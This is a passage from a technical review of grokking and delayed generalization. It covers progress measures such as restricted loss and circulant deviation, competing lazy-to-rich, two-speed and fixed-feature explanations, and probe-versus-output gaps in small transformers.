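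Knowing u also doesn't determine the shape of the function h, which could contain He4(z) or, say, z³ − 3z. We still have to fit h, but only as a function of one variable. The first KRR fit therefore contains the direction but doesn't use it to simplify the rest of the problem. The improvement comes from a separate step, in which an analyst projects the inputs or an algorithm such as RFM changes the kernel. This affects what we can say the original predictor has learned.

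## Structure that forms in training while test error stays flat

In the experiments above, the gap between a model's gradients and its predictions depends on the number of examples. A similar gap can appear during a single training run on a fixed dataset, when the model's internals change steadily for a long time before its predictions on new data improve.

The best-known case is grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in small transformers trained to fill in missing entries of arithmetic tables, such as x/y modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or order. After training on half of this table, a network was almost perfect on that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved for about 100,000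 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The test loss, however, rose until about step 100,000, presumably because the network became more confident in its wrong answers, and then fell.

A progress measure is a quantity, computed from a model's internals, that changes steadily while the model's test score is flat. Researchers have found such measures for several tasks.

### Sparse parities

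*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parities, which are targets that multiply k of the d input coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. A guess with k − 1 correct coordinates and one wrong is uncorrelated with the label, so it does no better than a coin flip. Many kinds of network nevertheless learned these targets, usually with a long plateau in error and then a rapid drop. Every training step used new examples, so the networks could not overfit, and training error was also flat during the plateau.

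Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not find the right coordinates by random search. Random search would often succeed early by luck, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. The time a run took also depended mainly on its initial weights and much less on which examples it drew.

They argue instead that the gradient favours the relevant coordinates from the start. Consider a single hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Let all its weights start at 1, and train it to maximise the average product of its output and the label. The average gradient then raises the weight on coordinate i in proportion to

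E[y·xᵢ·1(x1 + … + xd ≥ 0)],

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If coordinate i is relevant, y·xᵢ is a product of the other k − 1 relevant coordinates, because xᵢ² = 1. If it is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 coordinates, which has a weaker correlation with the sign of the sum. For d = 101 and k = 2, the expression is about 0.04 for a relevant coordinate and 0.0004 in size for an irrelevant one. A few thousand examples are enough to tell them apart. For k = 4, the value for a relevant coordinate is only about 0.0004, so finding it takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples.

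A simplified network shows why the error can stay flat while these weights grow. It divides the coordinates into k blocks with one relevant coordinate each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. On average, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights do not change. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights follow

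w(t) = 1/(1 − t).

If each block has 10,000 coordinates, the irrelevant ones add noise of about 100 to each sum. At t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but the error is still within 0.001 percentage points of 50%. At t = 0.97 the relevant weights have reached about 33, and the error is about 49%. The error then falls to almost zero in the last 3% of the training time. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of training spent at 49% error or more approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

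For ordinary networks, the progress measure was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau and behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

### Fourier components in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a trained network used, then measured how much of it was present earlier in training (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The network, a one-layer transformer, learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

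The trained network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k. It uses trigonometric identities to get from the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b. The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998. But different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies, so adding the terms for several frequencies widens the correct answer's lead. This network relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the outputs increased the loss considerably, and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

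Nanda and colleagues used these two deletions to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after everything except the five frequencies and a constant is deleted from the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after only those five frequencies are deleted.

| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
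| 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

At first the network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies, so deleting them does little harm. By epoch 9,400, deleting them causes a large loss on the same examples, although the ordinary training loss has stayed flat. The network has therefore changed how it produces answers it had already memorized. The sudden improvement on new pairs comes later, as weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution.

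### A kernel method that groks

Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel regression. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that recursive feature machines (RFMs) also grok modular arithmetic. RFMs alternate between fitting a kernel predictor and reweighting the inputs by the predictor's average gradient outer product (AGOP).

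The main experiments used a modulus of 61. The input had 122 coordinates, all zero except for a 1 among the first 61 to mark a and a 1 among the last 61 to mark b. The predictor gave a score to each of the 61 possible answers. One of the kernels was (xᵀMx′)², where the feature matrix M was the square root of the previous fit's AGOP. The fit had no ridge penalty and reproduced the training labels exactly, so the training loss was zero at every iteration. A slow decline in training loss therefore cannot explain the later improvement on new pairs, an explanation that is hard to rule out for a network trained by gradient descent.

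For about eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss was high and roughly constant. The loss then fell sharply and accuracy jumped to 100%. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all followed this pattern.

Accuracy starts near zero, below the 1.6% expected from random guessing, because the initial kernel measures similarity only by how many numbers two pairs share. A training pair that shares exactly one number with a test pair has a different sum, so the training pairs most similar to the test pair all support wrong answers.

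During the flat iterations, M moved steadily towards a block-circulant form. M consists of four 61 × 61 blocks, and the two off-diagonal blocks connect the coordinates for a with those for b. In a circulant block, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mallinar and colleagues define circulant deviation as the variation along these wrapped diagonals, relative to the size of the block, so an exactly circulant block scores 0. This deviation fell almost linearly for about the first ten iterations. AGOP alignment, the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one, also improved gradually from the start.

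In neural networks with one hidden layer, both measures also improved for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss did not. But Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that RFMs do worse than networks on arithmetic tasks when some training labels are wrong, the data are unbalanced, or the numbers are encoded in a more complicated way.

### Why circulant features solve the task

In a circulant block, the entry in row i and column j depends only on the difference j − i, so we can write it as c(j − i). Take two pairs, (a, b) and (a′, b′), that have no number in the same position. Apart from a small constant from the diagonal blocks, the quantity that the kernel squares is

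xᵀMx′ = c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b).

The differences a − b′ and a′ − b are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. Two pairs with the same sum therefore contribute the same entry twice, while two pairs with different sums contribute two different entries. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared total averages 4 when the sums match and 2 when they don't. With half the table used for training, there are about 30 examples of each sum, so this gap can add up to a clear signal.

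The argument works for almost any circulant block. To test this, Mallinar and colleagues generated random circulant blocks, transformed the inputs with them, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which learns no features. It did better than RFMs that had to learn features from the data. They also trained neural networks on 17.5% of the table. The networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 on the original inputs. This is stronger evidence than one curve moving before another, because it shows that supplying the structure is enough to make a simple predictor generalize.

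Circulant matrices also connect the RFM to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix rescales each of its Fourier components without mixing them. Mallinar and colleagues prove that kernel regression with suitable circulant features carries out the same kind of Fourier calculation. The theorem assumes that the training data include every pair and that each possible answer has its own feature matrix. It explains how such features can represent the solution, but not why an RFM finds them when trained on only some of the pairs.

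The learned features differ from the low-dimensional subspaces of the previous section. Modular addition can be written as a multi-index model with only four directions if a and b are each represented by the two coordinates of a point on a circle. Neither the RFM nor the networks learned this solution, and their feature matrices did not have low rank. Features can therefore become useful without reducing the input to a few directions.

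### Training sets that are too symmetric

The structure that forms can also be incomplete. In *Breaking Data Symmetry*, a 2026 follow-up, the RFM trained on every pair modulo 61 except the 61 doubles (a, a), which made up the test set. Training covered more than 98% of the table, but test accuracy was 0%. Removing one random training pair as well raised the accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. The quadratic kernel needed more removals and reached 91% after 200.

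*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* attributes this to a symmetry of the training set. Swapping a and b does not change their sum, and without the doubles (a, a), every training pair (a, b) has its partner (b, a) in the training set. The feature matrix then learns only this swap, which does not help with the doubles because it maps each one to itself. Removing a single pair breaks the symmetry by leaving its partner unmatched. When the experimenters removed pairs together with their partners, accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed.

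They then used the feature matrix from a failed run as the starting point for training on a random half of the table modulo 29. The new model was correct on a test pair exactly when the swapped pair was in its training set. The features had a clear task-related structure, but it supported only this kind of generalization. A researcher who saw that structure forming during training could easily have overestimated how well the model would generalize.

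### Changing the representation on purpose

If structure in the representation matters for generalization, encouraging or blocking that structure should change the outcome. Howe (2026) tested this with 95 training runs in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. Each run trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs (a, b), for up to 50,000 epochs. In most runs, an extra loss term pulled together the representations of training examples in the same group and pushed apart those in different groups. The pairs were grouped by their sum, by their difference a − b, or at random.

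The extra term also made the weights larger, which can itself affect grokking. Howe therefore added control runs without the term, in which the overall size of the weights matched the size recorded in the same-sum runs throughout training.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that reached 95% test accuracy | Median epochs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 10 | 19,950 |
| Grokfast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients | 5 | 5 | 16,150 |
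| Groups with the same sum | 30 | 22 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on strength |
| Groups with the same difference | 15 | 14 | 25,200 |
| Random groups | 20 | 0 | over 50,000 |
| Matched weight size, no groups | 15 | 0 | over 50,000 |

The random groups had the same sizes as the same-sum groups and used the same loss, so the different outcomes must come from which pairs were grouped together. The difference groups probably did little harm because a − b can be computed from the same cosines and sines as a + b. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped pairs by magnitude, which these periodic features cannot express, and only 1 of 15 runs generalized.

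The evidence that the correct structure speeds up learning is weaker. The fastest same-sum run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training from the same starting point. But some same-sum runs stalled, and ordinary training was more reliable. Howe attributes the stalls to the larger weights. With both the same-sum term and a limit on weight size, all ten runs generalized, at a median speed 8.6 times that of ordinary training.

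Howe also measured the representations every 50 epochs. One probe compared the similarity of held-out examples with the same sum to that of examples with different sums. Another measured how much of the number embeddings' Fourier power was in their eight strongest frequencies. In all 51 runs that generalized, at least one of these probes had crossed a low threshold by the time test accuracy reached 95%. The other 44 runs never generalized, so they don't test whether the probes give early warning. The similarity probe uses the representation just before the final linear readout. If examples with the same sum are already close together there, the network is close to an accurate readout, so some of the early warning is unsurprising.

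Crossing a threshold did not guarantee success within the time limit either. The threshold for the Fourier probe was 0.45, but Howe describes a stalled run that ended at 0.54 with a test accuracy of only 28%. However, every run that exceeded 0.8 on this probe generalized.

### Could the jump be an artifact of the metric?

A smooth improvement can look sudden if the score counts only complete successes. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities arise this way. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth trends after replotting the results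 with continuous metrics, but accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

This does not explain the RFM result, because the test loss there is a squared error with no threshold. Averaging over 61 outputs could still have hidden an improvement on the correct answer's output, since the target for the other 60 is zero. Mallinar and colleagues therefore plotted the loss on that output alone. It was flat for the same early iterations and then also fell sharply.

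A network's predictions can still change while its test loss stays flat. Nanda and colleagues calculate restricted loss by filtering the network's outputs, so those outputs must already contain some of the right pattern during the plateau. The usual loss doesn't reflect this because the rest of the output still outweighs it. Ordinary test performance does jump, but a metric designed for the task can show gradual progress in the outputs as well as in the features.

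Whether a jump is an artifact can also depend on what the experiment varies. When Mallinar and colleagues increased the training set size instead of the number of iterations, test accuracy rose sharply once the training set covered about 25% of the table, but test loss improved gradually. They accept that this jump may be an artifact of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

The evidence from language models is mixed too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored multiple-choice tests by the probability of the correct answer and by squared error, and still found that performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The runs fell into two groups even with a continuous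 error score, so a smooth average across runs can hide abrupt differences between them.

### Measures that need the finished model

Most of these progress measures depend on knowledge that nobody has when training begins. Restricted and excluded loss require the five frequencies that the finished network uses. AGOP alignment requires the final feature matrix, and circulant deviation requires knowing that the solution is circulant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, reports that researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

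This limits prediction more than explanation. If restricted loss falls during the plateau, the relevant structure was forming then, even if researchers could recognize it only later. A measure that compares a model with its own final state calls for more caution, because it reaches its maximum whatever the model learns. In Howe's matched-weight runs, none of which generalized, the representations became very similar to their final state early on because they stopped changing after the models memorized the training data. Circulant deviation is therefore better evidence than AGOP alignment, because it compares the features with a structure known to solve the task.

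Such a structure can be hard to recognise in advance. The feature matrix that an RFM learns for multiplication modulo 61 has no visible stripes until the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithm. Each nonzero number is a power of 2 modulo 61, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent, so multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. Someone who watched the original matrix during training without knowing this would have had little reason to expect a jump in accuracy.

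Some measures require less knowledge of what the network will finally learn. Barak and colleagues' weight-change measure can be computed during training without knowing which coordinates are relevant, but a large change alone doesn't show what the network is learning. Howe's Fourier probe can be used without knowing the final frequencies, but one must already know that Fourier components are worth measuring. Even with a complete account of the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would occur.

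## Why accuracy arrives late: competing explanations of grokking

In grokking, test accuracy rises long after a model has fitted its training data, and researchers disagree about why. The main explanations make different predictions about the model's representation during this delay.

| Explanation | Representation during the plateau | What sets the length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the kernel regime to feature learning | Stays close to its initial state until late | How lazy the training is, and how badly the initial kernel suits the task |
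| Slow representation and fast readout | Improves gradually from early in training | How much faster the readout adapts than the features |
| Fixed features | Does not change | How slowly the weights on those features settle |

### From the kernel regime to feature learning

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network that groks starts in the kernel regime. It first fits the training data with its initial features, which gives a poor predictor if those features don't suit the task. Later it changes its features and finds a solution that generalizes.

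Their main example has the target y = ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β of a D-dimensional Gaussian input. The network averages N hidden units and multiplies the result by α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Because φ is quadratic, the output depends on the weights only through their mean w̄ and the matrix M, which is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f(x) = α·w̄·x + (αε/2)·xᵀMx.

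In a wide network, w̄ starts at zero and M starts as the identity, so the degree rule applies to the initial tangent kernel, which needs about D² examples to learn this target. A network that aligns M with ββᵀ needs only about D. So when D = 100, with between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples, the kernel solution fails on new inputs but the network can learn a better one. Kumar and colleagues found grokking in this range. The network first approached the kernel solution, and the test loss fell only later, as the features aligned with β. With much more data, training and test loss would fall together. In *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues derived a formula for the gap between the two losses and found that the gap arises only when training reuses the same examples.

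The delay depends on the output scale α and on how well the initial kernel suits the task. A larger α makes training lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small α removes it. If α is extremely large, the network never gets beyond the kernel solution. In this example, the kernel's fit to the task depends on ε, which sets how much weight the kernel gives to quadratic functions. For other tasks, Kumar and colleagues measure the fit by the centred alignment between the initial tangent kernel and the labels. A well-aligned kernel generalizes without much feature learning, so the delay is short.

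Other work has proved versions of this account. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* shows that networks with large initial weights and a little weight decay stay near a kernel predictor for a long time during training, then switch sharply to a solution with small weights or a large margin. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also derives a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one. If this account is right, the delay is avoidable. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear networks first, attributes grokking to poor initialization and recommends starting in the rich regime, for example with smaller initial weights.

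### How weight decay affects the delay

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, which gradually favours solutions with smaller weights. Weight decay can't fully explain it, because Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and the network grokked while its weights grew. They suggest that large initial weights matter mainly because they make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight size and grokking are often correlated but that the cause of the correlation remains unclear.

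Weight decay does seem to set the length of the delay when it is present. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, a September 2026 paper, explain how it could also drive the change in features. They study networks trained with squared error and a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. The penalty prevents the network from fitting its training labels exactly. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, if the tangent kernel stays fixed, the fraction of each target component that remains unfitted is

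2λ/(μ + 2λ),

where μ is the component's kernel eigenvalue. With λ = 0.001, the network leaves 0.2% of a component with μ = 1 unfitted, but 17% of one with μ = 0.01. Most of the remaining error is therefore in directions that the current features represent poorly.

This error then changes the kernel. For a single component of the target, with size y, Pracher and colleagues derive the approximate equation

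dμ/dt = 2λ·(a·y/(μ + 2λ) − μ),

where a measures how strongly the remaining error increases the kernel's strength in that direction. The factor λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, so for small λ the features need a time of about 1/λ to develop. With a learning rate of η, that is about 1/(ηλ) training steps, and halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. A component that starts out stronger needs less time, in line with the role that Kumar and colleagues give to initial alignment.

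Accuracy can rise suddenly even when μ grows steadily, because the prediction for a test example becomes correct only when the correct answer's score overtakes the highest wrong one, and many examples may reach that point at about the same time. Pracher and colleagues tested the theory by training fully connected networks on modular addition at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and transformers at 1,890. For both architectures, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) when weight decay was weak. High weight decay prevented generalization, and even higher weight decay prevented the networks from fitting the training data.

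The derivation assumes that a is positive and roughly constant, which does not follow from the structure of the network. It also requires weight decay, because without it the fixed-kernel formula leaves no error. The theory therefore does not cover the example in which Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay.

A March 2026 paper, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), derives a similar rule from the size of the weights alone:

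delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²).

Here θ_mem is the network's weights when it has just memorized its training data, and θ_post is its weights after it generalizes. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction at each step. In the experiments, the ratio inside the logarithm ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηλ = 0.001, these ratios correspond to delays of about 2,000 and 3,300 steps, up to a constant factor. Truong and colleagues checked the rule in 293 runs and, at the moment of memorization, could forecast the remaining delay with an average error of about 35%.

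This helps predict when accuracy will rise, but it explains little about the features. The derivation assumes that once the network has fitted the data, it is linear in its weights, with a fixed feature map. This approximation is hard to justify from the theory, because the condition that would guarantee it requires a width well above 2,000, and the transformers had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues instead justify it by observing that the weights shrank almost exactly exponentially.

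Weight decay also complicates the evidence from the output scale α. Under squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α makes the gradient about α² times as large, so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction is wrong for AdamW, a common optimizer for transformers, because AdamW already adjusts for the size of the gradient. Dividing the learning rate by α² then slows training and also weakens weight decay, which AdamW multiplies by the learning rate. With α = 10, the product ηλ falls by a factor of 100, which by the rule above would lengthen the delay 100-fold even if laziness had no effect.

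When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and a larger α led to earlier generalization. They attribute this to α sharpening the output probabilities. They also found that the features of the training examples changed throughout training, unlike in the kernel regime. These results weaken the case for extending the explanation of the polynomial example to transformers. They don't affect the polynomial example itself, where Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, because the experiments covered only transformers on modular addition.

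### A slow representation and a fast readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues argue that the representation improves throughout the plateau, but more slowly than the readout adapts to the training set. They split each network at its last linear layer and follow the two parts separately.

Their main measure of the representation is its critical dimension, which is inversely proportional to the manifold capacity described earlier. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which we can randomly project the classes' clouds of points and still separate them with a linear classifier at least half the time. A lower value is better because it means the classes can be told apart along many directions.

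This is a stricter test than asking whether some linear readout works. Suppose two clouds lie on either side of a dividing line, each centred two standard deviations from it. A classifier that uses the best direction is right 98% of the time, however far the clouds spread along the line. A projection at 45 degrees to the best direction is also right 98% of the time if the spread along the line is a tenth of the spread across it, but only 58% of the time if the spread along the line is ten times the spread across it. The best readout is equally accurate in both cases, but the critical dimension is higher in the second.

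Chou and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a transformer on three tasks, using three random starting points for each pairing of network and task. The tasks were addition modulo 113, permutation composition (combining two reorderings of five items into one), and sparse parity with 3 relevant coordinates out of 40. They defined the onset of grokking as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. For sparse parity, where guessing is right half the time, they used 60% accuracy instead.

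The critical dimension fell gradually in all of these settings. Depending on the task and the network, roughly 5% to 50% of the total fall on test examples came before onset, compared with roughly 20% to 80% on training examples. At the upper end, the representation had improved a lot before accuracy began to rise. But 5% is close to what we would expect if the features had hardly changed before onset. The sparse-parity transformer is weak evidence either way, because it grokked from only one of its three starting points.

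A 2024 workshop paper, *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, also found that the tangent kernel changed well before test accuracy rose. But in its experiments, manifold capacity jumped at the same time as accuracy. Part of the disagreement may arise because capacity is inversely related to critical dimension. Suppose the critical dimension falls from 100 to 50 during the plateau and then to 10. About 56% of the fall happens during the plateau, but only 11% of the rise in capacity does, so the same change looks more sudden when measured by capacity.

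Chou and colleagues studied the readout by measuring the centred alignment between the last-layer representations and the labels. Under simplifying assumptions, higher alignment means that a new readout trained on the frozen features would learn faster at first. Before onset, alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples. The gap was usually largest between memorization and onset, and shrank as test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training set.

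This conclusion goes slightly beyond what was measured. The alignment formula uses the representations and labels but not the readout's weights, so the gap shows that the features grouped training examples by label better than they grouped test examples. Some of the bias that Chou and colleagues attribute to the readout may therefore lie in the features.

The gap was much smaller in control runs that did not grok, but these runs differed from the grokking runs in several ways. For permutation composition, the fully connected network had 10,800 training examples in the control and 6,000 in the grokking run, and more data would tend to narrow the gap anyway. The modular-addition transformer gives a cleaner comparison because it had 3,797 examples in both conditions, but its control had a smaller output scale and a higher effective learning rate. Kumar and colleagues would also use a smaller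 output scale to remove the delay, so the controls don't favour one explanation over the other.

The results refute the strict lazy-to-rich account that Chou and colleagues argue against, in which the features stay frozen until test accuracy starts to rise. Kumar and colleagues can accept a weaker version, in which the features improve early on but too slowly to make much difference to the test loss. In their theory, α sets the rate of feature learning, and a low rate need not be zero. On this reading, the two groups describe much the same process and disagree about how much slower feature learning is at first than later.

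The more specific claim that the early network behaves like kernel ridge regression (KRR) with its initial kernel is harder to defend for these tasks. A direct test would compare the network's predictions during the plateau with those of its initial tangent kernel. A close match is less likely because the features move continuously, but it is still possible because features can move without changing predictions much.

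### Delay without new features

Accuracy can also rise late when the features never change. Miller and colleagues found grokking in linear regression, and *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) explains how it can happen in a linear classifier. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. Gradient descent trains it on two classes whose best boundary passes through the origin, so the correct value of b is zero.

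At first, all the training examples influence the bias b, which stays near zero if the classes are equally large. Later, only the examples closest to the boundary influence it. If one class has more of these, they push b away from zero, and the classifier starts to misclassify test examples near the boundary. b then settles at a fixed value while the norm of the weight vector w keeps growing. The boundary's distance from its correct position is |b|/‖w‖, so the boundary slowly moves back and test accuracy recovers.

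This is slow because w grows only as log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance that remains at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000. Training accuracy can be perfect throughout if no training example lies between the two positions of the boundary. The representation here is the input itself, so it does not change during training.

Vedantam and colleagues note that some delays reported earlier in linear models had narrower causes. One came from comparing training loss with test accuracy, and another appeared only when the classes were almost impossible to separate. In their own setting, the delay appears in accuracy itself, and the classes have a clear margin between them.

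An October 2026 paper, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), analyses a model in which the useful feature is in the input from the start. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input contains the feature εy, where ε is small, together with d random numbers z that have nothing to do with the label. The model is

f(x) = u·v·εy + w·z,

and training adjusts u, v and w. If we write θ = εuv, the test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

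One experiment used 400 training examples and 360 random features. By chance, that many random features can explain about 90% of the variance of the training labels. A rough calculation shows this is enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, while test accuracy remains at 50%. Meanwhile, θ grows slowly because the useful feature is weak and u and v start small. Test accuracy is about 63% at θ = 0.5 and doesn't reach 95% until θ is about 0.83.

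Using 395 random features adds a further delay, because their weights shrink so slowly that test accuracy can stay below its target even when θ is close to 1. By then the model has learned to use the right feature, but noise from the random features still makes its predictions less accurate. None of this requires weight decay, and too much weight decay keeps θ so low that the model never reaches 95% accuracy.

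Whether this model learns features depends on the definition. Training only increases the coefficient of a feature that was already available. But that feature's weight in the tangent kernel, which is proportional to u² + v², also grows during training, so the model is not strictly lazy. The linear classifier avoids this ambiguity because its tangent kernel is constant.

Therefore, neither a late rise in accuracy nor a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) proves feature learning. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with weight decay show the same scaling. In modular arithmetic, experiments that changed the features directly provide better evidence. In one of them, random circulant features allowed an ordinary kernel to generalize.

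### When the training recipe damages the representation

One well-known example of grokking seems to have less to do with discovering a task's structure. In 2022, Liu and colleagues produced delayed generalization on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by multiplying a network's initial weights by more than four and training it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times normal size and trained for 200,000 epochs. Test accuracy rose to about 80%. They compare this with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which was probably trained on far more images.

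Before test accuracy rose, the accuracy of a linear probe on the last layer fell and the critical dimension increased, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout had overfitted more than it had to, given the features. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. The control changed the weights and the number of images together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

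Kumar and colleagues also use MNIST to support the lazy-to-rich account, and large initial weights push a network towards the kernel regime. But a network in that regime should keep its features about as useful as they were at the start. Here the features moved early and became less useful, so the amount of movement was again a poor guide to their quality. Chou and colleagues call this spurious grokking. The rise in test accuracy is real, but they attribute the delay to a badly adjusted readout on top of damaged features, and they attribute both problems to the training recipe.

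They reach a similar diagnosis for epoch-wise double descent, in which test accuracy rises, falls and then rises again during a single run. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% or 20% of the training images wrong labels. While test accuracy was falling, the probe's accuracy levelled off, the critical dimension increased and the alignment between features and labels dropped. The probe also did better than the network on the correct labels, so the readout was using the available features poorly. Without wrong labels, the dip in accuracy disappeared, as did the warning signs.

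The diagnosis is less convincing for the final rise. During that phase, the training features matched the noisy labels better than the correct ones. This could explain why accuracy was lower than it should have been, but not why it was improving.

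## Probes and outputs in transformers and language models

The grokking experiments mostly used small networks that learned a single artificial task. For larger transformers and language models, researchers usually look for a similar gap by comparing a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's own answers. A probe can do better than the model because the readout uses the features poorly, or because the model gives the correct answer a high score without producing it. The probe may also be detecting facts that the model memorized, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model handles new cases.

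### Answer tokens in small transformers

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model trained on eight tasks at once, including copying, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned once the model's accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. For five of the six sizes, Billa also trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states to predict the next token of the correct answer.

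At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, the probe always scored higher than the model. At the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model got 46% of modular-arithmetic answers right, while the probe got 79% of the tokens right. For copying five digits, the figures were 0% and 81%. This looks like a gap between representation and readout. The readout in these models is more constrained than a probe, because the output layer shares its weights with the input embeddings.

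But the model's score counts whole answers, while the probe's counts individual tokens. This difference matters for parity, where the models spell out ODD and EVEN letter by letter. If the input already contains the correct earlier letters, as it does in normal training, only the first letter is hard to predict. A probe that guesses the first letter at random and gets the rest right would average 6 letters out of 7, or 86%. The parity probes scored between 87% and 94%, so some did hardly better than guessing the first letter. A probe with 75% accuracy on individual digits would get about 48% of whole answers right if its errors were independent, compared with the model's 43%.

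Modular arithmetic is a better test, since about nine in ten of its answers at this level have one digit. Across all five model sizes, the probes scored between 79% and 82%, and the models between 46% and 50%. The probes may still have had an advantage. Only 313 different questions exist at this level, and Billa trained and tested each probe on a total of 200 examples. If Billa drew the examples at random and allowed repeats, about 40% of the test questions would also have been in the probe's training set.

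The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison. Accuracy at the last checkpoint before it passes 50% will often be just below 50%. In 14 of the 15 comparisons for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the model was already 41% to 50% accurate, so it could partly do the task. The copying result doesn't have this problem, but that gap was short, with the smallest model going from 0% to more than 50% within 100 training steps.

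Training may also contribute little to some of the high scores. Billa notes that probes for tasks such as comparing two numbers do well even on models with random weights.

### The 49,000-step gap in Pythia-2.8B

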